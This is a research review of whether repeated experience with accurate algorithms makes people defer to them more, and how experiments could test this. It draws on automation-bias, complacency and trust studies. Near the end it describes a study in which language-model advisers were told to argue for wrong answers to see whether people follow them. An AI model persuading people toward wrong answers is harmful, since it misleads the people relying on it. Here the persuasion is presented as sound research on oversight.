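# Does repeated experience with accurate algorithms make people defer to them more, and how can an experiment test it?

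## The hypothesis and where it comes from

Algorithmic advice is a score, prediction or recommendation that a computer system gives to a person who then makes the decision. American judges see risk scores before they decide whether to release a defendant, doctors see suggested diagnoses, and benefits offices see which applications a system rates as suspicious. Most of these people use the same system repeatedly. One hypothesis is that repeated experience with an accurate algorithm makes people trust it more and follow it more often, perhaps even when it is wrong.

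The hypothesis is that people defer more to an algorithm after repeated experience of its being accurate. Suppose a caseworker in a benefits office handles forty applications a day, each with an algorithm's score from 1 to 10 for how likely it is to contain an error. In her first week, she reads every file in full before looking at the score. After six months she has seen several thousand scores, and those she could check were nearly always right. She then gets a file that scores 9, but the papers look in order. If the hypothesis is correct, she is more likely to go with the score now than she would have been in her first week. That could be reasonable, because she has learned that the scores are usually right, but it could also mean that she has stopped reading the papers.

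### Trust, reliance and deference

Trust here means a person's belief or attitude that the algorithm will perform well, and researchers usually measure it by asking people. The standard definition, from Lee and See's literature review *Trust in automation*, which covers engineering and psychology, is "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose by it. Reliance is the behaviour of using or following the algorithm's advice, whether or not the advice is right.

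Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance using a framework from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Trust comes early in that sequence, so many other factors can intervene before anyone acts. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may also have a low opinion of a system and still have to rely on it. Higher trust ratings after a month of use therefore do not show that people behave differently.

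Measuring reliance does not separate deference from independent agreement. Suppose the caseworker opens a file, spots an income that does not match the tax record and marks the file for investigation. The score was 9, so her decision agrees with it, but she would have done the same without it. In the next file she finds nothing wrong, sees a 9 and marks the file anyway. This is deference, which means following advice against one's own judgement or against evidence in view. Deference can be the better decision, for example if the score drew on a bank record that she cannot see and the applicant did hide an account.

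A third file has a score of 9 because the system counted one salary twice, and the two identical payslips are in front of her. If she marks this file too, she has overrelied, meaning that she has followed incorrect advice that she could have recognised as incorrect. Raees and Papangelis use the word more broadly, for any acceptance of incorrect advice. The narrower sense is more useful for judging people, because nobody can guard against an error they have no way to detect.

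Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms of it in aviation and monitoring work: overlooking problems that a system fails to flag, and acting on incorrect advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments with AI support, they moved their own estimate across a 25% threshold to the AI's side. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560), but the 560 include assessments on which the AI was right, so the rate on wrong advice must have been higher.

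Algorithm aversion means avoiding an algorithm that does at least as well as the alternative, classically after seeing it make a mistake. A colleague of the caseworker would be averse in this sense if he had once noticed the duplicated salary and had ignored the scores ever since, even though they catch more errors than he does. Aversion and automation bias may not be two ends of one scale. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public. The cadets were less susceptible to automation bias, but the results also suggest that reducing one of the two problems does not automatically reduce the other.

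### Three experiments in the Netherlands

Human-factors researchers had long worried about complacency, which is checking an automated system less than its record warrants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) developed the hypothesis about officials and modern algorithms in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, although they were studying a different question, whether automation bias also occurs in public administration. Earlier work had documented this bias mainly in aviation and healthcare. The answer matters to governments because rules such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation treat human intervention as a safeguard against algorithmic mistakes.

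Each participant played a member of a school board that had hired three teachers for a trial period and could keep only two. A table showed a personnel officer's short written assessment of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted the teacher's future performance. The scores were 4, 6 and 8, and the teacher with the 4 never had the worst written assessment, so participants had to choose between following the score and following the assessment. Dismissing the teacher with the 4 counted as following the score. Some participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the score, and the rest read that consultants had. Both groups read that the score was 95% accurate. The scenario resembles the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job over an algorithmic score despite a record of good work.

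Earlier experiments on risk scores in American courts compared decisions made with a score to decisions made without one, and any difference might have come from seeing a professional-looking number, whatever its source. If everyone sees the same number, labeled as coming from either an algorithm or a human expert, a difference between the groups can only come from the label.

Studies 1 and 2 used Dutch citizens, who suit the role because volunteers sit on Dutch school boards. Study 3 used civil servants.

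| Study | Participants | Followed the score, "algorithm" | Followed the score, "human expert" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (February 2020) | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 2 (March 2020) | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1 and 2 pooled | 1,509 citizens | 11.1% | 10.5% |
| 3 (February 2021) | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

In the pooled sample, the algorithm's advantage over the human expert was 0.6 percentage points, well within chance. The odds ratio was 1.07, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.77 to 1.48. If 10.5% of people follow the human expert, that interval is compatible with about 8% to 15% following the algorithm. The result rules out a large general preference for algorithmic advice, but not a small one.

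About one citizen in ten followed the score against the written evidence, but the experiments did not find that people were more willing to do so when the score came from an algorithm. It is also not clear that those who followed the score made a mistake, since they had read that it was 95% accurate and never learned how the teachers turned out. The experiments therefore cannot distinguish sensible deference from overreliance. They also involved only a single decision, and participants read about the algorithm's accuracy but had no experience of it.

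The Dutch childcare benefits scandal reached its peak while Alon-Barkat and Busuioc were preparing Study 3. The tax authorities had used a learning algorithm, with nationality among its predictors, to select benefit applications for closer scrutiny, and officials had then checked those applications by hand. The authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, many of them with dual nationality, and demanded repayments, some of tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary report appeared in December 2020, the government resigned in mid-January, and the survey went out on 2 February. The civil servants followed the score significantly less often when they believed an algorithm had produced it (odds ratio 0.54, p = 0.006). A third of them mentioned the scandal unprompted when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms.

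The overall rates in study 3 are not directly comparable with those in the first two studies. Every civil servant saw the harshest version of the conflict, in which the teacher with the 4 had the best written assessment of the three, while the citizens saw either that version or a milder one. This difference does not affect the comparison between the two labels within study 3.

Studies 2 and 3 also varied the name of the low-scoring teacher. Among citizens of Dutch descent, 12.3% followed the score against a teacher with a Moroccan surname and 8.6% against one with a Dutch surname, whichever adviser had supplied it. Civil servants showed the reverse pattern, at 5.0% for the Moroccan surname and 8.3% for the Dutch one. Deference depends partly on whom the advice is about, so an experiment on the effect of experience has to keep that constant.

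### The conjecture

In transport, by contrast, people have deferred to automation even as it failed. Lee and See describe how the pilots of an Airbus A320 did not take over as the autopilot crashed the aircraft, and how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Laboratory studies in aviation and healthcare have also found excessive deference. Why do professionals in those fields defer so readily when Dutch citizens and civil servants did not?

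Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the difference comes from people's past experience with algorithms. Pilots and clinicians routinely use reliable automation and have come to trust it. The citizens in studies 1 and 2 had little exposure to algorithms in government, and only 21% of those who received the algorithmic advice knew that public bodies used algorithms. The civil servants in study 3 had been exposed to them, but not in a way that would build trust. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore conjecture that experience with high-performing systems might reduce scepticism and lead to "higher levels of deference over repeated interactions". They call for follow-up studies in which participants use the algorithm repeatedly, so that researchers can track changes in trust.

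The conjecture is plausible, but it explains the gap after the fact, and the two settings differ in far more than experience. A pilot has trained on the system, works under time pressure and watches several instruments at once. A survey participant had three teachers to compare, all the evidence in one table and no other work to do. Any of these differences could account for the gap, and comparing two bodies of literature cannot establish which one does.

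Habits can also change in ways other than greater deference. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026), which examines how to design such experiments, models people who drift towards automation bias, people who tire of alerts and people whose reliance becomes better calibrated.

### Earlier findings that point both ways

Two well-known sets of experiments had already tested how people treat algorithms at a single moment. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies, each with between 206 and 1,036 participants, in which people chose whether to stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's. Some first watched the model make 10 or 15 forecasts, with the right answer shown after each, and they were less likely to choose the model than people who hadn't watched it. Of those who saw both the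 model and the human forecast, 83% saw the model do better, and even they tended to abandon it. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite preference among people who had seen no forecasts from either source. Participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" and guessed again. Weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first guess to the advice that the final guess covers, averaged 0.45 when the advice was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 when the same advice was attributed to other people.

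The two findings are more compatible than their titles suggest. In the control groups of Dietvorst and colleagues, who had not watched the model either, participants preferred the model or were indifferent, as Logg and colleagues note. People seem to start out fairly well disposed toward algorithms and to become less so once they see mistakes. This is some evidence against the hypothesis, since the only kind of experience tested made people less willing to use a better forecaster. But participants saw only ten or fifteen cases, far fewer than a caseworker would see in six months at a benefits office, and both models made obvious errors.

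### What counts as experience

Study 3 in the Netherlands shows the risk of using survey questions about familiarity to study experience. Of the civil servants, 63% knew before the survey that public bodies used algorithms, and reluctance to follow the algorithm was associated with that knowledge. Among the 498 who did not know, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the human expert, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc take this as a sign that the scandal, rather than a deeper distrust of machines, explains the result. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The group is small, its difference is in the same direction as in the rest of the sample, and people who follow the news about government algorithms may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

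The episode does show that "familiar" can mean "has heard of a disaster". An analyst who used the familiarity question to measure experience would have concluded that experience lowers deference. In studies 1 and 2, answers to the same question were not significantly related to whether people followed the algorithm. Logg and colleagues instead asked how certain people were that they knew what an algorithm is, and those who reported more certainty took less advice from both humans and algorithms. None of these questions measures whether people have used a system and found it right, which is the experience the hypothesis concerns.

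An algorithm can outperform people and still fall short of what they expect of it. In the larger of the two airline-traffic studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, the task was to rank American states by number of departing passengers. People who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states perfectly, but it ranked only 6 correctly. Those who had seen its forecasts still expected about 15. Yet the human forecasters made nearly twice as much error as the model. An experimenter who promises participants a "good" algorithm therefore has to decide whether that means better than people or as good as participants expect. The timing of mistakes may matter too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which early interactions with a system strongly shaped later behaviour, so a mistake on the second case may have a different effect from one on the two-hundredth.

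### Four claims to test

The conjecture packs several statements into one sentence, and each could be true while the others are false.

1. Trust rises. People who have worked with a well-performing algorithm expect more of it than people who have not.
2. Deference rises. They follow it more often when their own judgement or the evidence in view points the other way.
3. Good performance is the cause. The same amount of work with a poorer algorithm does not produce the same rise.
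4. The rise is larger than the one that an equally good human adviser would bring about.

Trust could rise while deference stays flat. After six months, the caseworker may think more highly of the score but also read files better than she used to, so she has less reason to defer when she disagrees with it. Deference could also rise without trust, because she is tired, her manager dislikes exceptions, or agreeing with the score has become a habit. These other explanations are why the claim about performance is stated separately. People who use a tool for months grow quicker and less careful with it, whatever its quality. To show that accuracy caused the increase in deference, an experiment must compare people who have had equal practice with algorithms of different accuracy.

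The comparison with a human adviser calls for the most careful wording. Write D_A(t) for the share of conflicting cases on which people follow an algorithm after t cases of experience, and D_H(t) for the same share with a human adviser who has an identical record. The claim is then

D_A(t) − D_A(0) > D_H(t) − D_H(0).

The Dutch experiments estimated only D_A(0) − D_H(0), the gap in deference before people have any experience with the adviser, which was close to zero among the citizens. They don't show how much deference to either kind of adviser grows with experience. People also learn to trust reliable colleagues. If the caseworker's deference to a human consultant with the same record would have grown just as much, then she is learning about the algorithm as she would about any source of advice, and the fact that it is an algorithm doesn't explain the growth.

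All four claims could be true without anyone being worse off, because deferring more to an algorithm that is more accurate than the person usually improves decisions. The harm Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had in mind arises when people follow poor advice despite evidence against it, as with the duplicated payslip. A study must include such cases to test whether experience makes people do this more often.

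## Why good experience might raise deference

Suppose that after six months the caseworker is more likely to mark the file with the duplicated payslip. She may have learned that the scores are usually right, or she may have stopped reading files because she seldom found anything in them. She may have got into the habit of marking every file scored 9, or lost some of her skill at spotting a salary counted twice. Each of these would raise her deference, but a manager would respond to each differently, and an experiment can distinguish them.

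### Learning from a track record

People may simply keep count of how often the algorithm is right. The Beta–Bernoulli rule, a standard formula from probability theory, describes how a consistent learner would do this. She starts with a guess, p0, about the algorithm's accuracy, and holds it as firmly as if she had already seen S cases. After some experience, her estimate is

p = (S·p0 + successes) / (S + trials).

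*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) uses this rule as a benchmark for how people's beliefs about an AI should change. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) models people's reported trust in robots with the same mathematics.

Suppose the caseworker starts with p0 = 0.6 and S = 10, as if she had seen the algorithm get six files out of ten right. One success would raise her estimate to 7/11, about 64%, and one failure would lower it to 6/11, about 55%. Suppose she is also right on 75% of files when she works alone. Because her only options are to investigate or not, exactly one of them is right when she and the algorithm disagree. After six straight successes, her estimate of the algorithm's accuracy is 12/16, or 75%, so she has no reason to prefer either side. After the seventh,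 it is 13/17, or 76.5%. From then on she should side with the algorithm, unless something about the file makes her more certain than usual.

How much she gains by switching depends on whether she and the algorithm make mistakes independently, meaning that an error by one makes an error by the other on the same file no more or less likely. If they do, the algorithm is right and she is wrong on 0.765 × 0.25 = 19.1% of files, and the reverse happens on 0.75 × 0.235 = 17.6%. The algorithm is then right in only 52% of their disagreements. At an estimated accuracy of 95%, it would be right in 86% of them. Even if their mistakes are not independent, whichever is right more often overall must also be right in more of the disagreements, because files on which both are right add equally to both records.

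But the 75% is an average. When the caseworker has two identical payslips in front of her, her chance of being right is close to 100%, and she should not follow the score instead, whatever its realistic track record. So if caseworkers learn from the track record, they should defer more on doubtful files and very little on clear ones.

The number of successes she needs to switch depends on how firmly she holds her first guess. With S = 5 she would switch after four, and with S = 20 after thirteen. Biswas and colleagues used S = 10 for some participants whose own answers gave no usable value, and they also tried 5 and 20 in their reanalysis, *The Belief Update Gate* (2026). Real people may take longer to switch, since reported beliefs in the experiment moved only about half as far as they would under the rule.

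The rule works the same way for a human consultant, but a person who starts with a lower opinion of an adviser has more room to raise it. With S = 10, twenty straight successes take someone who began at 40% to 80%, a gain of 40 points, and someone who began at 60% to 87%, a gain of 27. Deference to an algorithm could therefore grow faster than deference to an equally good human just because people doubted the algorithm more at the start.

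### Checking less because it rarely pays

A good record also makes it less worthwhile to look for errors. Let d be the chance that a check catches an error if there is one, L the loss from an error that gets through, and c the cost of a check. If the caseworker wants to keep her total costs down, she should check as long as

(1 − p)·d·L > c.

Suppose a check takes 5 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and each missed error adds 100 minutes of work later. She should then expect checking to save time only if she thinks the chance of an error is above 5/80, or 6.25%, which means she estimates the algorithm's accuracy at below 93.75%. If she starts with the same belief as before, her estimate reaches exactly 93.75% after 54 straight successes, and she should stop checking after the 55th.

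A 95% accurate algorithm would produce 55 straight successes only about 6% of the time. If it made errors at its usual rate, she would reach the threshold after about 270 files, a little under seven working days at forty files a day. With a 90% accurate algorithm, her estimate would settle below the threshold, and she should keep checking indefinitely.

Another way to set the threshold is to ask how many error-free checks would establish, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is no higher than 6.25%. The answer is 47, using a formula that *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies to AI drafts. The caseworker can count a success only when she knows the file's outcome, so her record stops growing once she stops checking and nobody tells her how the cases turned out. If she counts each unchecked score as another success, her trust will keep rising without any new evidence. The simple rule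 also leaves out the information a check provides. A far-sighted caseworker would keep checking a few files even above the threshold, to find out whether the algorithm had got worse.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses the same logic in a mathematical model of workers who decide how much to hand over to an AI and how hard to check it. In the model, the benefit of catching an error also depends on how likely the worker is to get the task right when she redoes it, and on how much effort that takes. Workers with no psychological bias can still reduce their oversight in ways that hurt their employer, because they weigh their own effort and losses. If an uncaught error does ten times as much harm once the applicant's losses are counted, the threshold rises to 99.375%, which takes 631 straight successes to pass. Between the 55th and the 631st success, the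 caseworker has good reason to stop checking even though the public has good reason to want her to continue.

Paying her for accurate decisions might close that gap, but the incentive needed grows as the algorithm improves. To make a 5-minute check worthwhile, an uncaught error would have to cost her the equivalent of 625 minutes of her time if the algorithm is 99% accurate, and 6,250 minutes if it is 99.9% accurate. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of keeping people checking grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

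Some users describe their behaviour similarly. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve regular users of generative AI. One had examined the system's work at first, but said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another would not use the output directly when a task was important, as the rule predicts for a larger L. Twelve people's recollections cannot show how common this is, and "mindless" could equally describe a habit.

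### Complacency

The caseworker in the example is justified by the algorithm's record if she stops checking at 94%. Stopping at 85% would be complacent, because a check then still saves 12 minutes on average and takes only 5.

People may stop checking an automated system too early because other work needs their attention. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the human-factors research and explained complacency mainly in this way. It occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. An operator may watch a gauge less often because another job needs her hands and eyes, whatever she thinks of the gauge.

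Complacency is hard to tell apart from a sensible response to a heavy workload. When other work is waiting, each check also delays that work. If the delay makes a check in the example equivalent to losing 8 minutes instead of 5, the threshold falls from 93.75% to 90%, and 31 straight successes are enough to pass it. A busy caseworker who checks less than a colleague with time to spare may be applying the same rule correctly. A researcher can call her complacent only after establishing how much she would have lost by checking and how much harm the errors would have done.

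High trust is not evidence of complacency either. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, and overtrust only when it exceeds that. They also describe poor resolution, in which large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. A caseworker with poor resolution would trust an algorithm that is right 80% of the time nearly as much as one that is right 98% of the time, and could trust the first too much and the second too little. In an experiment they cite, people who scored high on a questionnaire about their tendency towards complacency detected 53.4% of automation failures when reliability was constant, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. This suggests that asking people how trusting they are is a poor way to find out who will miss errors.

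### Habit

Deference could also grow without any change in what the caseworker believes. Several times a day for months, she sees a 9, marks the file and opens the next one, until seeing a 9 is enough to make her mark the file. Her deference would then depend on how often she had repeated the routine, not on whether the scores had been 98% or 80% accurate.

*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* shows that a theory can explain reduced monitoring without starting from people's opinions. Connectionist models represent learning as gradual changes in the connections between simple units. This one reproduces the decline in monitoring under automation and the finding that periodically returning control to the operator helps prevent it. This makes a habit-like process plausible but does not rule out other explanations of the same findings.

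People who use a tool regardless of the situation may be acting out of habit. Young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of how people perceive dependence on AI chatbots, associated dependence with both frequent use and "acontextual" use, meaning use across many contexts whether or not it is appropriate. Frequency alone would not distinguish habit from learning, because people also have good reason to use an accurate tool often. Continued use on tasks where they know the tool does badly would be stronger evidence of habit.

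Habit can also follow learning. The caseworker may stop checking for a good reason in her third month and still not be checking in her ninth, after an update has made the scores worse. To detect this, an experiment has to change the algorithm's accuracy or the stakes of an error after people have settled into a routine. People who are responding to the algorithm's record or the stakes should adjust once they learn of the change, while those acting from habit should not.

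### Declining skill or confidence

The caseworker's own ability, held constant so far, may fall if she stops practising, which would make deference more sensible even if the algorithm's record did not improve. Suppose her accuracy when working alone drops from 75% to 70%. She should then side with the algorithm after four straight successes instead of seven. If her chance of catching an error drops from 80% to 50%, checking stops being worthwhile once the algorithm's estimated accuracy reaches 90%, after 31 successes instead of 55. This can reinforce itself, because checking less gives her less practice, which makes each check less useful.

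Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model this loop by assuming that people rely more on an AI when it outperforms them and lose skill on work they hand over. Two people who start out slightly different can end up with one skilled and independent and the other unskilled and fully reliant. A better AI makes the unskilled outcome more likely because relying on it becomes attractive earlier and stays attractive for longer. The model shows that this outcome is possible but does not estimate how often it occurs.

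Losing confidence would also make people defer more, even if they lost no skill. A caseworker who sees the algorithm correct her repeatedly may come to doubt herself more than her results justify. Researchers have long modelled reliance as a comparison between trust in the automation and confidence in oneself, although Biswas and colleagues found that beliefs about the AI mattered more.

A researcher has to take the algorithm away and measure how well people work without it to distinguish lost skill from lost confidence. The skilling effect is the difference in unaided performance between people who have just lost the algorithm's advice and people who never had it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* notes that this effect can be positive as well as negative, since people may also learn from good advice, and that evidence of deskilling is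 still at an early stage.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who had asked an AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, while people who had not asked solved 3.86. The participants decided for themselves whether to ask, so the difference may be because weaker solvers asked more often. One user whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed complained that their coding skills were "getting rusty", but that feeling could reflect a loss of skill, a loss of confidence or both.

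### What pushes the other way

Even a very good algorithm makes mistakes, and seeing one can undo much of the deference built up over a long record. Some of this loss is ordinary learning. After seven straight successes, the caseworker estimates the algorithm's accuracy at 76.5%. One error lowers that estimate to 72.2%, below her own accuracy of 75%, and she needs to see three more successes before she should side with the algorithm again. After 55 straight successes, a single error makes checking worthwhile again, and it remains so until she has seen 15 more successes. The more accurate she believes the algorithm to be, the more an error moves her estimate compared with a success.

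*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports the common finding that trust falls more after a failure than it rises after a success. This imbalance can be rational, because the Beta–Bernoulli rule also produces it whenever the estimate is above 50%. The drop counts as algorithm aversion only if it is larger than the rule would produce, or if it leads people to choose a worse forecaster, as in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues. An error may also break a habit. One interviewed user said that an AI's citation of a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it".

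False alarms can lower deference to a system that is accurate overall. Suppose that 20 of 2,000 applications contain errors, and that the algorithm classifies 95% of both the faulty and the sound ones correctly. It flags 19 of the faulty applications, but also 99 of the 1,980 sound ones, so only 16% of its flags are right. The caseworker will soon notice that most flags are wrong. She might reasonably conclude that a flag needs only a quick look. Or she might stop looking at all, and miss the 19 correct flags too. This happens in warning fatigue, where people come to dismiss repeated alerts automatically (de Jong, 2026, *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*).

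The most useful thing she could learn is where the algorithm fails. Lee and See call trust functionally specific when it tracks the capabilities of particular parts or functions of a system, and temporally specific when it tracks changes over time or between situations. If the scores are right on 98% of files with one employer but only 70% of files with two, and one file in ten has two employers, the algorithm is about 95% accurate overall. Yet someone who is right 75% of the time on both kinds of file should overrule it whenever there are two employers. As she discovers this, she will follow more of its good advice and less of its bad advice. Her overall rate of following it might hardly change, so reporting only that rate could hide the improvement.

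### When deference exceeds the record

More deference is often the right response to good experience, even when it leads to more avoidable mistakes. Suppose the algorithm is 98% accurate and the caseworker knows it. Among 1,000 files, 20 scores are wrong. If she checks every file, she spends 5,000 minutes and catches 16 of the errors, which saves 1,600 minutes. If she checks none, she follows 16 wrong scores that she could have caught. Each of those 16 counts as overreliance, but the policy of not checking saves her 3,400 minutes overall compared with checking every file.

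A planted-error trial, in which the experimenter deliberately makes the advice wrong, would detect only the 16 kinds of mistake and not the time saved. A rise in the number of planted errors that people follow therefore doesn't by itself show that they have come to defer too much. Showing that requires comparing their deference with the level their experience justified.

Excessive deference is easiest to establish when checking takes almost no effort. If both payslips are on the screen and the caseworker has already read them, following the score saves her no checking time. A researcher can also compare people's stated beliefs with the evidence they have seen. Someone who has seen 55 successes and puts the algorithm's accuracy at 99.9% has gone well beyond that evidence, unless she had other reasons to think so highly of it. Deference has also stopped reflecting the algorithm's record if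 it grows as much with a poor algorithm as with a good one, or if people keep accepting unchecked advice after learning that errors have become ten times as harmful.

In Lijo's model, people decide how many minutes to spend checking, and those who underestimate the error rate finish sooner but let more errors through. Suppose someone needs 5 minutes on average to find an error when there is one, and believes the AI errs a tenth as often as it does. If the error rate is high enough that she still does some checking, she finishes each task about 12 minutes sooner but is 33.5 minutes worse off overall once the missed errors are counted. Overestimating the error rate tenfold leaves her only about 7 minutes worse off. When Lijo told AI reviewers that a drafter's error rate was a tenth of its true value, they became faster and less accurate, but this doesn't show whether people would respond the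 same way.

The caseworker's first week may also be a poor baseline. She may have checked too much then because she expected the algorithm to be right only 60% of the time. As she learns how accurate it is, she will check less and miss more errors, and this may be an improvement. Researchers who compare her only with her former self would count it as growing overreliance.

### What each explanation predicts

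The table shows the differences that each explanation, taken alone, would predict between people with long experience of an accurate algorithm and people with little. Several explanations may apply at once. The rows for a visible error and for false alarms give the predicted change after those events. "Wrong advice" means advice that the person could have recognised as wrong.

| Explanation | Stated trust | Following right advice | Following wrong advice | Checking effort | Performance once the tool is removed |
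|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from a track record | Rises with the record | Rises | Rises on doubtful cases, hardly at all on clear ones | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Checking less because it rarely pays | Rises with the record | Rises | Rises | Falls, but recovers if stakes or error rates rise | Unchanged at first |
| Complacency | Rises or stays the same | Rises | Rises more than the record warrants | Falls too far, especially when other tasks compete | Unchanged at first |
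| Habit | Unchanged | Rises with repetition | Rises with repetition | Falls, whatever the record or stakes | Unchanged at first |
| Declining skill | Unchanged | Rises | Rises | Unchanged or lower, and each check catches less | Worse than among people who never had the tool |
| Declining confidence | Unchanged | Rises | Rises | Unchanged | Unchanged, though people feel less sure |
| A visible error | Falls | Falls | Falls | Rises | Unchanged |
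| Fatigue with false alarms | Falls | Falls for correct alerts | Falls for false alerts | Falls | Unchanged |
| Learning where the algorithm fails | Rises for some cases, falls for others | Rises | Falls | Shifts to the cases where it is weak | Unchanged or better |

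## What experiments with repeated advice have found

In most experiments on repeated advice, the participant answers a question in each round, sees the advice and then gives a final answer. If the first answer differs from the advice and the final answer matches it, the participant has deferred. Researchers vary how accurate the advice is and whether participants learn the right answers, and measure how trust or deference changes. The rounds are usually short and fit into one sitting. Even 300 rounds are no more cases than the caseworker in the benefits office handles in a week and a half.

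### Does trust follow accuracy?

When an algorithm's accuracy stays constant, people who work with a more accurate one come to trust it more. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, 75 participants worked with automation that was more reliable for some than for others. After 40 trials, those with more reliable automation reported higher trust, as did those who were more inclined to trust automation from the start. In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), participants estimated prison sentences for 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI whose accuracy was either high or low. Stated trust in the accurate AI rose over the 20 cases, while reliance on it did not decline. This supports the claim that good experience raises trust, but it is weaker evidence about deference, because reliance may not have changed.

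The link is weaker when accuracy changes over time. Researchers at Dalhousie University in Canada showed people images of blue and orange squares in a ratio of 51 to 49 and asked which colour was more common, while an automated aid recommended an answer. Over six blocks of 50 trials, the aid's reliability either rose from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50%. In the first version, 98 participants did the task without learning the right answers, and trust fell in both groups, even as one group's aid approached 100% reliability. Another 49 people started with an aid that was 70% reliable, and their trust rose for four blocks and then levelled off. An aid that starts out no better than chance may lose people's trust for a long time.

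Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, measured reliance directly by having participants answer before they saw the recommendation. Among the 80 people analysed, average trust stayed flat in both groups, but reliance followed the aid's reliability. The share of disagreements in which people switched to the aid's answer rose by about 2 percentage points per block when the aid was improving and fell by about 3 when it was getting worse. Neither trend was significant on its own, but the difference between them was (p < 0.001). A flat average may also hide people who gained trust and others who lost it, which is one reason Biswas and colleagues ask separately whether a person's reported belief changes and by how much.

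Reliance measured in this way can rise with an aid's reliability even if people have learned nothing about the aid. Suppose a participant's first answers are right 70% of the time, independently of the aid's. When the two disagree, the aid is right 30% of the time if it is 50% reliable, and always right if it is 100% reliable. Suppose also that she is less sure of her wrong answers than of her right ones, so she switches in 50% of disagreements when the aid is right and in 40% when it is wrong. As the aid improves, her overall switching rate rises from 43% to 50%, although her responses to right and wrong advice have not changed. Holland and colleagues counted switches to right and wrong advice together, so their result does not show that people became more willing to defer.

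Showing people the right answer after every trial did not make trust follow reliability either. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, gave this feedback to 80 participants in the same colour task. Trust barely changed over the 300 trials, but it was higher throughout in the group that had started with the perfect aid. The test of this difference seems to treat each person's blocks as separate observations, so its p-value (below 0.001) is probably too small.

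Early experience has also mattered in longer studies. In one, people searched for housing over several sessions with a system that gave accurate or inaccurate advice. Their trust developed slowly and was strongly influenced by first impressions. *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a 2025 doctoral thesis, includes a delivery-planning experiment with four sessions over two weeks. Across the thesis's experiments, some early experiences anchored people's behaviour, so that for a time they relied on the AI too much or too little. Two caseworkers with the same algorithm could therefore trust it to different degrees because one started before an update and the other after it.

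Steady performance can affect how well people monitor a system, regardless of how much they say they trust it. In a flight-simulation experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had participants do manual tasks while automation handled another part of the system. Participants missed many more of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures well in both cases. This fits the explanation that complacency arises when other tasks compete for attention. The experiment does not show that a better record makes people miss more failures, because it compared constant with varying reliability.

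### Do people learn without being told the right answers?

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people need to see the right answers to learn from an adviser's record. Participants in their four experiments answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered those questions again.

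In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI. In Experiment 4, it was either GPT-5 or another participant. Jones and colleagues told the adviser which answer to argue for, so they could control whether it was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer. Some participants in Experiment 3 had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint that named an answer. The table shows how many participants switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth round.

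| Experiment and adviser | Participants | Right answers shown? | Switched after four right | Switched after two right | Switched after none right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI conversation | 123 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI conversation | 128 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI conversation | 106 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI conversation | 97 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
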